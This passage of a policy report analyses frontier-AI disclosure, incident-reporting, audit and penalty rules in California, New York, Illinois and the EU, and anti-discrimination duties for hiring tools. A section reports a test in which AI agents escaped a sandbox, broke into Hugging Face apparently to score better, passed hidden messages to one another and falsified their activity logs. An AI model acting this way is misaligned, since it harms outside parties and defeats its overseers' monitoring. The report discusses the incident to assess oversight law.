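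New York also requires a form of registration. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with the state's financial services department before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model there. The statement names the developer's owners and contacts, and the developer must renew it every two years and help pay for the office that oversees the law. WXXI News, in *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (October 2026), reported that registration would start in November 2026, before the act itself takes effect. The department must publish a list of the companies that have filed, so anyone will be able to see when a company that clearly should have filed has not.

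The final act has no whistleblower chapter, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, but New York's general labour law already protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. LawAI notes that this law also covers contractors and harm to a single person. The contractor who tests Larkfield's models might therefore be better protected in New York than in California.

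### Europe's confidential reports

The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce those risks and to report serious incidents. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, explains in its Safety and Security chapter how a provider can do so. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it meets the act's requirements.

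Signatories write their own frameworks, as in California, but the Code specifies much more of the process. They must analyse four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must decide in advance what level of risk they will accept and not proceed with a model that exceeds it.

The Commission's AI Office receives the framework and a detailed report on each model, while the public gets summarised versions, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. This lets the regulator read material that a company would redact from a website, but journalists and academics see less than they do under SB 53. An employee without access to the documents also can't easily compare the company's practice with what it told the regulator.

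The Code's incident deadlines depend on the type of harm and run from when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved:

| Type of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

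The provider then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and files a final report within 60 days of resolving it. A short first report followed by updates suits these incidents because a developer often knows that something serious has happened weeks before it understands why.

### The developer's own plan or someone else's standard

California, New York and the EU all start from a framework that the developer writes. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on this model and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts that use it. A legislature or agency could instead set a standard that every developer must meet, such as a required test or a maximum level of risk.

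Developers have most of the expertise, which is one reason to let them write the plan. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53 (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a rule written too early may entrench a bad method, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report presents disclosure as a way to collect the evidence for better rules. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues similarly that the field has no agreed standards on dangerous behaviour, and that disclosure leaves room to experiment. A test written into a statute could be useless within a year if every new model gets a perfect score.

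One objection is that a company can set itself weak standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the statute gives the state no systematic way to check whether the company meets even those.

Companies that write their own plans also have a reason to promise less. Suppose Larkfield promises outside testing of every model and skips it once, while a competitor promises internal review "where appropriate" and never uses outside testers. Larkfield took more precautions, but only Larkfield has broken the law, so its lawyers will advise it to promise less next year.

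This is a good reason to impose outside standards only where someone could write good ones now. No one can yet say with much confidence how much help with biology is too much, or which test measures it best, so there is a reasonable case for letting developers propose answers and defend them in public. But some requirements don't depend on new science, such as requiring a framework to name the person who approves a release, or a company to report a break-in by its own model. A legislature can write these into the statute and leave the technical thresholds to the developer.

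California State Senator Josh Becker's proposed Frontier AI Safety Act would require major developers to devote a set percentage of their research to safety, report that spending publicly and undergo independent verification, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026).

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them. The agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to do better on the test. KQED reports that the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased OpenAI model.

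OpenAI's August technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI connected the attack to its own test on 20 July and publicly acknowledged its models' role soon afterwards. A spokesperson said the company had also been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities. In late August, OpenAI published its fuller account, alongside findings from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations it had allowed to investigate.

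No one was required to report the incident to California officials. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

He was plainly right about most of the definition. The clauses on weights and on loss of control both require death or bodily injury, and there is no sign that anyone was hurt. The law lists autonomous cyberattacks as a type of catastrophic risk, but this attack fell far below its threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage.

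The deception clause is a closer call. METR found that the agents had left hidden messages for one another and falsified parts of their own activity logs, which looks a lot like deceiving the developer to subvert its monitoring. The law's exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so the exclusion does not apply, although KQED reported that it did. The remaining question is whether the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". One could argue that it did, because the agents escaped control and attacked a real company, or that it did not, because a model that steals data is still a long way from causing $1 billion in damage. Snow testified about two weeks before METR published its findings, so his answer should not settle how the clause applies to them.

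New York's amended act would not have changed the result, because it uses the same four-part definition and was not yet in force. The version that the legislature first passed, as published by the New York State Senate, was broader. It covered certain incidents, including some autonomous behaviour by a frontier model, that provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", whether or not harm had followed. It would probably have covered the attack, and Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have as well.

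In Europe, the attack fits the Code's category of a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI has signed the Code, so if GPT-5.6 Sol was on the EU market at the time, the company probably had to file a confidential report with the AI Office.

The table counts each deadline from 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection.

| Rule | Does it cover the intrusion? | Deadline | Last date to report |
|---|---|---|---|
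| California SB 53 | No, according to Cal OES; arguable under the deception clause | 15 days | 4 August |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same definition; takes effect in January 2027 | 72 hours | 23 July |
| New York RAISE Act, as first passed | Probably | 72 hours | 23 July |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes, according to Wiener | 72 hours | 23 July |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably, if the model was on the EU market | 5 days | 25 July |

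These dates could be too late, because Mission Local reports that OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May. Under a reasonable-belief trigger, the reporting period might have begun before 20 July, depending on what OpenAI's staff knew. METR and Redwood can't resolve this, because they agreed to examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July and not to assess how well OpenAI had responded. A regulator with the power to demand records would not have needed to accept such limits.

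### Drafting against the likely failures

A duty to report should cover near misses as well as disasters. Under SB 53, most incidents are reportable only if they injure or kill someone, and some very large harms never qualify. LawAI points out that the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes cyberattacks that a person directs a model to carry out, whatever their scale. A criminal could therefore use Larkfield's model to cause $2 billion of damage in a cyberattack without creating a reportable incident. Separate incidents that each kill a few people may not count either, because the 50-person threshold applies to a single incident.

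Listing events that developers must report regardless of the damage would work better than lowering the threshold, though that would also help. For example, a statute could require a report whenever a frontier model gains unauthorised access to a system outside the developer's control, including during a test. That would have covered the Hugging Face attack and the similar incidents that Anthropic and Meta disclosed afterwards. Cal OES told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", and a duty that covered every phishing email would overwhelm the office with reports. This duty would apply only when the model itself gained the unauthorised access. OpenAI might well accept such a change, since it publicly asked California to strengthen SB 53 a month after the attack (Fortune, 2026).

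If Larkfield promises "appropriate" safeguards for "significant" risks, the attorney general will struggle to prove that it broke its promise. Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026), an unsigned article, says that OpenAI answered such an accusation by calling its own framework's wording "ambiguous". The article is weak evidence of what OpenAI did, but any company with a loosely written framework could use the same defence. New York's original bill had a good remedy, which was to require developers to describe their safety rules in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether they had followed them. California could add the same requirement without setting any technical standard.

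SB 53 lets a developer change its framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it could weaken the framework just before releasing a model. Suppose a developer's model fails a required test on 1 March. The developer deletes the requirement that day, releases the model on 3 March and publishes the new framework on 31 March. The attorney general could argue that the old framework still applied on 3 March, or that leaving it on the website was misleading, but the statute isn't clear on either point. This scenario is realistic. A Future of Life Institute index cited by KQED found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development at certain red lines. A statute could require developers to publish any change before it takes effect, and hold each model to the framework that applied when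 its final tests began.

Larkfield could redact too much, because it decides for itself what counts as a trade secret and readers can't tell whether a blacked-out paragraph hides a valuable method or an embarrassing test result. The statute requires the company to keep the full version but not to give anyone a copy. If developers had to file unredacted documents confidentially with the state, as the EU's Code largely requires, an official could check whether each redaction was necessary, and the public could still read the redacted version.

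## Auditing disclosures and penalising breaches

An official can learn from Larkfield's unredacted framework what the company promised, but not whether it kept the promise. Suppose Larkfield states in its transparency report that its safety panel approved extra safeguards before the company released a model that could help a novice with dangerous biology. The panel may never have met, may have met a week after the release, or may have relied on a test too easy to reveal the danger. Even if the report is accurate, the safeguards may be too weak.

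The table lists the main ways to check, roughly from weakest to strongest. The White House Accord comes last because it depends entirely on the companies' consent.

| Arrangement | Who picks and pays the checker | What the checker sees | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney general alone (California's SB 53) | The state | Published documents, complaints and whistleblowers' evidence | The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation |
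| Annual compliance audit (Illinois, from 2028) | The developer | Unredacted documents and other necessary material, under the developer's security rules | The developer publishes a redacted report; the attorney general can sue |
| State-designated verifier (California's SB 813) | The developer, if it wants one | Whatever the contract allows | Nothing automatic |
| Licensed verifier (FRONTIER bill) | The developer, from a federal list | Unredacted records, staff and systems | The verifier reports to a federal official, within 72 hours if the danger is imminent |
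| European Commission | The Commission | Documents it requests, and the model itself if they are not enough | The Commission can demand changes and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
| White House Accord | The company | Whatever the company allows | No legal penalty |

### Reading what developers publish

SB 53 leaves checking disclosures to California's attorney general. Anyone can easily spot a missing report or one that omits a promised test.

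A false report is much harder to catch. If Larkfield writes that its panel approved the release when the panel never met, the report will still match the framework, and the attorney general will probably learn the truth only from an employee. This arrangement costs very little, but it mostly shows whether a company has published what the law requires.

### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits. Under SB 315, large frontier developers must hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) presents that date as giving developers time to build a compliance programme. The enrolled text from the Illinois General Assembly also delays the duty to have a framework until that day, although the rest of the act takes effect a year earlier.

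Larkfield would choose and pay its own auditor. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier-model safety. These rules prevent the most blatant conflicts of interest, but Larkfield can still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year. The act doesn't define "financial interest", so it's unclear whether an auditor could also sell Larkfield consulting services.

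The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted copies of published documents. Larkfield may require the auditor to read them on its premises and restrict note-taking. Some of these restrictions are sensible for documents that describe how to make a weapon, but applying them to ordinary meeting records would make a careful audit very difficult.

In the biology example, the auditor would ask for the test results, the panel's minutes and the release date, and easily discover that the panel had met too late. The auditor must state in the report whether Larkfield "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the safeguards the panel approved were strong enough, so a developer with a weak framework could get a clean audit every year.

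The audit covers only the act's section on frameworks, transparency reports and related statements, not the section on incident reporting. An auditor who came across an unreported incident would have a clear duty to mention it only if Larkfield had also departed from its framework.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, Larkfield must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Officials can request access to the report, but only with redactions. This is odd, because the act's public-records exemption covers unredacted audit reports held by those officials. A drafter who copies the Illinois text should state that officials receive the full version.

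A bad audit carries no automatic penalty, but failing to follow the framework is itself a violation, so the attorney general could get most of the evidence for a lawsuit from the audit report. The Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper, reported that legislators amended the audit provisions after Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the emergency management agency and a group called Secure AI raised concerns. The amendments clarified auditors' qualifications, the content of the audit and the protection of proprietary information.

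### Registering and licensing auditors

The quality of an audit depends on the auditor, and nobody has much experience of auditing frontier developers. Governor Newsom signed two bills on this problem on 9 September 2026. The final text of the first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating independent verification organisations. The criteria must cover technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the company under review. The agency must also write procedures for suspending a verifier, for example after a cybersecurity lapse or a misleading audit report.

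Developers don't have to hire a designated verifier. If one does, the verifier may charge market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The verifier must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and funding, but not on what it found at each company.

According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have created a commission to write a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard" for auditors. Under the final law, applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. Two verifiers could use different tests on the same Larkfield model and disagree, and a reader would have no official standard for comparing their conclusions.

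The second bill, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists it as chapter 178 of the year's statutes. The July 2025 version would have let the public report an auditor's misconduct. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reported an estimated cost to the state of $5 million to $10 million a year. Later amendments may have changed the cost.

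California will have a way to identify competent auditors, but SB 53 doesn't require frontier developers to use them. The two laws could still be useful in Illinois, where developers will need auditors starting on the day California's criteria are due.

The FRONTIER bill in Congress would require large developers to have an annual compliance audit, in almost the same terms as Illinois's. Very large developers would also have to retain a verifier licensed by the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The verifier would judge whether the developer's precautions were adequate and whether the developer followed them.

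The bill's test of adequacy is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $1 billion a year and might cause a disaster costing $100 billion. If the chance of that disaster is 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected annual loss is $100 million and the model passes, but at 1 in 50 the loss is $2 billion and it fails. No one can currently estimate this probability well enough to distinguish those two cases, so the verifier's conclusion would depend heavily on its assumptions.

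The bill is stronger on procedure. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives would require the verifier to report at least every six months and to send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer simultaneously, so the developer couldn't edit it first. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it will respond, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether the response is adequate. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could restrict the model. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time and review redactions that look too broad.

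A less urgent bad finding might have little effect. The bill penalises a developer that denies access or fails to respond to a report, but sets no specific penalty for rejecting the verifier's recommendations. Whether the developer has to act on such a finding would depend largely on rules the bill requires the Under Secretary to write on when corrective action is mandatory.

Very few companies would meet the top threshold, so a verifier might have only two clients. If they were of similar size, losing one would halve its revenue, which gives it a strong reason to avoid conflict with them. The bill also gives it a reason to be strict, since it could lose its licence if models it approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards. But the bill protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. The only exception is for deaths and serious physical injuries caused by wilful misconduct,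 which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

A better arrangement would have the government assign the verifier and recover the cost through a levy on developers. Illinois already imposes a similar levy, charging large developers a proportionate share of the cost of running its act. Developers could reasonably object to opening their most sensitive systems to a firm they distrust. A statute could address that concern by letting each developer reject one or two of the proposed firms.

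### A regulator that can test the model

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can request a provider's documents and, if they aren't sufficient, evaluate the model. It can appoint outside experts for this and demand access through the model's programming interface or to its source code. It can also require the provider to reduce a risk or to restrict or withdraw the model. It has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

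Larkfield would have no say in who examined its model. The Commission's experts could repeat the biology test and compare their result with the one in Larkfield's report, which an Illinois compliance auditor doesn't have to do. A repeated test is the best evidence any of these arrangements can offer about the model itself, but it is limited, because if the experts can't get dangerous help from the model, someone with more time or a better method still might.

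METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 in API credits (payment for running a developer's models), according to California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. OpenAI provided the credits free, and METR used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. METR, which could not otherwise have afforded the work, relied on the company it was investigating for both its computing budget and its main tool. At that price, a dozen investigations a year would cost about $4.8 million, which a public regulator could easily recover from developers.

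### The White House Accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on the subject, and Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord. He called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court.

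Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more demanding commitment in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to embed third-party evaluators inside the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

An embedded evaluator could notice before a release that Larkfield's safety panel had not met, while an annual auditor might discover this 11 months later, when millions of people were already using the model. Embedding is therefore potentially the most informative of these arrangements, but the company can end it or restrict what the evaluators publish. To make embedding dependable, a legislature could give evaluators a right to report to the state without the company's permission, and require the company to explain publicly if it removes them.

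Voluntary commitments can still have some legal effect. SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. If Larkfield falsely claimed that an outside auditor had approved its safeguards, California could sue, even though no law required the audit.

### What a breach costs

A developer with revenue of $47 billion a year, within the range of leading AI companies in 2026, earns about $89,000 a minute. California's maximum penalty for one violation equals about 11 minutes of the developer's revenue. An EU fine of 3% of annual revenue would be about $1.4 billion.

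| Maximum penalty | As a share of $47 billion a year | As a share of Larkfield's $2 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| California: $1 million for one violation | 11 minutes | 4.4 hours |
| Illinois: $3 million for a repeat violation | 34 minutes | 13 hours |
| FRONTIER bill: $90 million for one violation lasting 90 days | 17 hours | 16 days |
| EU: 3% of worldwide turnover | 11 days ($1.4 billion) | 11 days ($60 million) |

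Illinois's maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, the same as California's. The FRONTIER bill also sets a limit of $1 million, but counts each day as a separate violation. In the EU, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

The state totals depend on how courts count violations. If Larkfield skips a promised test on five models, the attorney general would presumably claim five violations and Larkfield would argue for one. A statute can settle this by making each model, or each day, a separate violation.

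Another gap is that Illinois's civil penalty for breaching the main duties, like California's, applies only to large frontier developers. Tarn, the start-up with little revenue, has basic duties in both states but faces no civil penalty under these acts if it ignores them. The FRONTIER bill would penalise any frontier developer that breached the equivalent duties.

A penalty deters only if the company expects to pay it. Suppose that running a promised test would delay a launch by a month and cost Larkfield $40 million in sales. If there is a 10% chance that the state discovers the omission and wins in court, California's maximum penalty of $1 million has an expected cost of $100,000. The penalty would have to be $400 million to match the lost sales. If an annual audit raised the chance to 80%, $50 million would be enough. Audits therefore let a legislature deter equally well with much smaller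 fines, though $1 million or $3 million would still be far too small in this case.

A court order can also matter more than a financial penalty. The FRONTIER bill lets the attorney general seek an injunction ordering the developer to comply, and a developer that ignores it risks contempt of court. The Illinois act's penalty section provides only for financial penalties.

### Contracts, lawsuits and reputation

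A company that breaches its published framework can lose customers as well as pay a fine. Suppose 40 customers each pay Larkfield $5 million a year under contracts that let them leave if it breaches its framework. An audit report describing a serious breach would put $200 million a year at risk, 200 times California's maximum penalty. Customers can negotiate such a clause only because the framework is public, and they must learn of the breach to use it.

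Lawsuits over actual harm could cost Larkfield even more. If its model contributed to a disaster, victims could sue under ordinary negligence law, where the $1 million limit doesn't apply. Their lawyers would use the framework as evidence of precautions that Larkfield thought reasonable, and an earlier audit that had warned of a deviation would be very damaging. SB 813 makes an audit that follows its standards relevant but not conclusive in such a case, so a good audit would help Larkfield's defence. Investors might also sue if the company had raised money on the strength of false safety claims.

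None of the three state laws gives the public a new right to sue over a missing or false disclosure. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's site, reports that Illinois and New York expressly rule out such a right, while California has no equivalent disclaimer. Illinois's act also preserves rights and remedies under other laws, so a negligence claim would survive there. In California, safety staff who sue over retaliation can ask for an injunction and their legal fees.

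Reputation also seems to matter. OpenAI let METR and Redwood investigate the Hugging Face attack even though no law obliged it to. Public attention was intense by then, and a company has much less reason to invite investigators when only its own staff know that something went wrong.

### The enforcement record to December 2026

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The best-known accusation that a company had broken it came a month later, after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" in cyber capability as a precaution, and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the company released it without safeguards that its own framework required at that level. OpenAI denied breaking the law, arguing in part that the framework was ambiguous. No court or regulator has publicly decided who was right.

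The Hugging Face attack was more serious but produced no case under SB 53, because Cal OES concluded that the law didn't require a report. As far as is publicly known, California's attorney general had not sued or penalised any developer under SB 53 by December 2026. That doesn't show that every developer complied, because attorneys general often investigate without announcing it, and California's has no regular audits that would reveal a breach.

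There is no public record of the Commission using its new powers to fine a provider or formally request information from one. It has had the power to fine for only four months, and it can request documents without publicising the request. New York's and Illinois's acts are not yet in force. Legislators therefore have no completed case yet that shows how courts interpret these duties or what a mandatory audit of an American frontier developer finds.

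### What studies of disclosure have found

Researchers have measured how much AI companies disclose, which is easier than measuring whether the disclosures are true. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies out of 100, using 100 indicators of what a company could disclose, such as the computing power it used. The indicators cover the resources that go into a model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. Seven companies prepared their own reports. The researchers gathered information on the other six themselves, with some help from AI agents whose findings they checked by hand.

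The average score was about 41. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models. Most published the results of many risk and capability tests but gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests. A model trained on the test questions can score well without having the ability the test is supposed to measure.

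The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025, but these years aren't directly comparable. In 2024, companies could add new information in reports they submitted for the index, which explains much of that year's rise. In 2025, the researchers changed the indicators and added companies. The new companies can't account for the whole decline, because Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI all scored lower than the year before, by an average of 15.5 points. Harder questions could explain some of that drop, but the researchers also found companies withholding facts they had previously published. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

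The index also suggests that reputation has a limited effect on how much companies disclose. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues infer that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one. If they are right, public rankings may discourage the worst secrecy without producing the detail that a regulator needs.

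Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher on the index than those that didn't, mostly because they disclosed more about topics such as usage policies. The Code may have contributed little to this difference, because companies that were already more open may have been readier to sign. A high score doesn't mean that a company is safe, because companies earn credit for disclosing dangerous test results as well as reassuring ones.

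*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three reasons why laws that require developers to describe their training data, such as California's AB 2013, can fail even when companies disclose information. First, the required information may not serve the law's purpose. If the aim is to protect personal data, for instance, a general description of the dataset won't tell someone whether her records are in it. Second, enforcement may be weak, because no one can tell from a finished model whether people consented to the use of their data. Third, accurate information may change nothing if neither developers nor the public act on it.

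Safety disclosures have similar problems, though some are easier to check. Outsiders can test a released model for dangerous capabilities, whereas testing can't show whether somebody signed a consent form. But they can't test a model that the developer uses only internally, or see what the safety panel knew when it approved a release. There is no good substitute for having an auditor with access to records check those facts.

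Only about one in 3,000 documentation pages on Hugging Face mentioned the EU's AI Act in a relevant way a month after the European Commission gained its power to fine. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched more than 4.2 million of these public pages, called "cards", for models, datasets and applications, and found 1,394 with relevant mentions. Two people classified the matches by hand and agreed on 96% of them.

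Of those, 81% made a short statement about compliance or responsibility, often asserting that the model complied or that users were responsible for their own compliance. The statements were mostly about who was responsible and seldom explained how anyone had complied. One developer claimed an exemption because its model fell below 10^23 operations, treating a figure from the Commission's non-binding guidelines as if it were in the act. Users' complaints were a weak check. The researchers found 15 discussions alleging violations, ten of them started by the same user.

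These numbers don't measure compliance. A developer can comply without naming the act, the search excluded non-English pages, and many people who upload to Hugging Face may have few or no duties under the act. Almost none of them are frontier developers. The study is better evidence that a legal duty to document a model doesn't by itself produce documentation an outsider can check. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues also cite an earlier study that supports this. It compared 100 model cards with the AI Act's documentation requirements and found that technical details were usually present but safety information was largely missing.

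Nobody appears to have published a systematic study of compliance with SB 53. Researchers could start one from public documents by listing every promise in each developer's framework and checking the transparency reports for evidence that the developer kept it. They would also need to count the promises too vague to check, and that count alone would be useful to legislators.

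## Writing consumer and civil-rights duties for automated decisions

Discrimination law applied to Dunmore's hiring long before any state passed an AI act. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and it makes no exception for decisions an employer leaves to software. Other federal laws cover discrimination by age or disability, and discrimination in credit and housing. Most states also have their own discrimination laws. A drafter has to decide what a new law would add beyond these.

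Disparate treatment, or intentional discrimination, is the simpler claim, but intent is hard to prove, and with a trained model there may be none. A model can learn from past hires that continuous employment is a good sign without anyone at Larkfield or Dunmore wanting to hire fewer women.

Disparate impact claims don't require proof of discriminatory intent. The Supreme Court recognised them in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a case about a power company whose diploma and test requirements excluded Black workers at a much higher rate than white workers and had no proven connection to the jobs. Under Title VII, the applicant first shows that a particular practice caused a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the applicant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer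 refused to adopt. President Trump told federal agencies in April 2025 to give disparate impact claims low priority, which leaves more of the enforcement to the states.

### The four-fifths test

Federal agencies adopted a quick test for such disparities in 1978. It compares the rates at which different groups pass a selection step. If one group's rate is below four-fifths (80%) of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally treat the gap as evidence of adverse impact.

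Suppose 100 men and 60 women apply to one Dunmore store, and the model passes 50 of the men and 18 of the women:

- men: 50 ÷ 100 = 50%
- women: 18 ÷ 60 = 30%
- ratio: 30% ÷ 50% = 0.6

The ratio is below 0.8, so the test flags the tool. If six more women had passed, their rate would have been 40% and the ratio 0.8.

The result is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove discrimination, partly because the ratio doesn't account for sample size. If 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women had passed, the ratio would also be 0.6, but a gap that large would arise by chance about two times in three, and the tool would meet the test if one more woman had passed. With 160 applicants, chance would produce such a gap only a little over 1% of the time. In a very large pool, the test can miss a real disparity. If 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,100 of 10,000 women pass, the ratio is 0.82 and the tool meets the test,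 even though 900 fewer women passed and chance can't plausibly explain the difference.

The test also doesn't account for the reason for the gap. Dunmore might have a good defence if the job involved driving a forklift and the tool passed only people with a licence, but a much weaker one if the tool had marked applicants down for career breaks that don't affect how well they stack shelves.

### Measures of fairness that conflict

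A law that only requires employers to make their tools fair leaves open which measure of fairness to use. Suppose more of the men had worked in a warehouse, and as a result exactly 50 of the men and 18 of the women would do the job well. A perfectly accurate tool would pass only those 68 people, and would still score 0.6 on the four-fifths test. To pass women at the same 50% rate as men, it would have to pass 30 of them, including 12 who wouldn't do the job well. Only 60% of the women who passed would then succeed, compared with all of the men who passed.

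Real tools make mistakes, which creates another conflict. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) that when groups differ in this way, an imperfect tool can't be equally reliable about the people it passes in each group and also have the same wrongful acceptance rate and the same wrongful rejection rate for every group.

Nobody knows how rejected applicants would have performed. Employers often use managers' past ratings as a substitute, and those ratings may be biased too. A vendor that claims its tool is accurate for both sexes therefore needs to show evidence of where its measure of good performance came from.

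Title VII bars Dunmore from fixing the ratio by adding points to women's scores or giving them a lower cut-off, but Dunmore can change what the tool measures. If career breaks don't predict performance, dropping them from the score for everyone would probably help women and make the tool more accurate.

### The drafter's menu

| Duty | What Dunmore would have to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
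| Duty of care | Take reasonable steps against discrimination it could foresee | Nobody knows what is reasonable until a court decides |
| Impact assessment | Record the tool's purpose, data, risks and safeguards, and update the record | Dunmore assesses itself |
| Bias audit | Compare pass rates across groups, preferably through an outside auditor | Needs data on applicants' race and sex, and a choice of measure |
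| Notice | Tell applicants that software will score them | People who need the job will apply anyway |
| Explanation | Give a rejected applicant the main reasons | One person's reasons rarely reveal a pattern |
| Correction | Fix errors in an applicant's record | Helps only if there was an error |
| Human review | Have a trained person reconsider the decision | The reviewer may defer to the score, or the job may be gone |
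| Ban on fully automated decisions | Have a person make every decision | A person can approve the software's choices in bulk |

A duty of care, an impact assessment or a bias audit can address disparate impact because each requires someone to consider the tool's effect on all applicants. Notice, explanation, correction and human review can't, because they apply to one person at a time.

Bans suit a few severe decisions, such as dismissal. A 2026 California measure, for example, is directed against firing workers by AI alone. The EU's data-protection law has restricted solely automated decisions with serious effects since 2018, with exceptions for consent, contracts and decisions authorised by law. It is difficult to define what the human reviewer has to do. If a Dunmore recruiter approved all 3,600 of the model's rejections in four hours, she would spend an average of four seconds on each.

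### Colorado's two laws

Colorado has enacted two quite different sets of these duties. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) was mainly about preventing discrimination. Legislators postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026, as Scace (2026) explains in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, and replaced it before that date. Its successor, SB 26-189, is mainly about telling people about automated decisions that affected them.

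| Subject | SB 24-205 (never took effect) | SB 26-189 (from 1 January 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Developers and deployers must use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | None; existing discrimination law applies |
| Risk-management programme | Required of deployers | None |
| Impact assessment | Every year, and within 90 days of a substantial change | None |
| Check for actual discrimination | Every year | None |
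| Report of discovered discrimination | To the attorney general within 90 days | None |
| Public statement on the tools and their risks | Required of developers and deployers | None |
| Notice before the decision | Directly to the person where possible, with the tool's purpose and a plain description | That the tool is in use; a prominent link or posting is enough |
| Explanation after a bad outcome | Principal reasons, the AI's contribution, and the types and sources of data | Within 30 days, the decision and the tool's role; data types and sources on request |
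| Correction | Incorrect personal data | Incorrect or materially inaccurate personal data, but not opinions, predictions or scores |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
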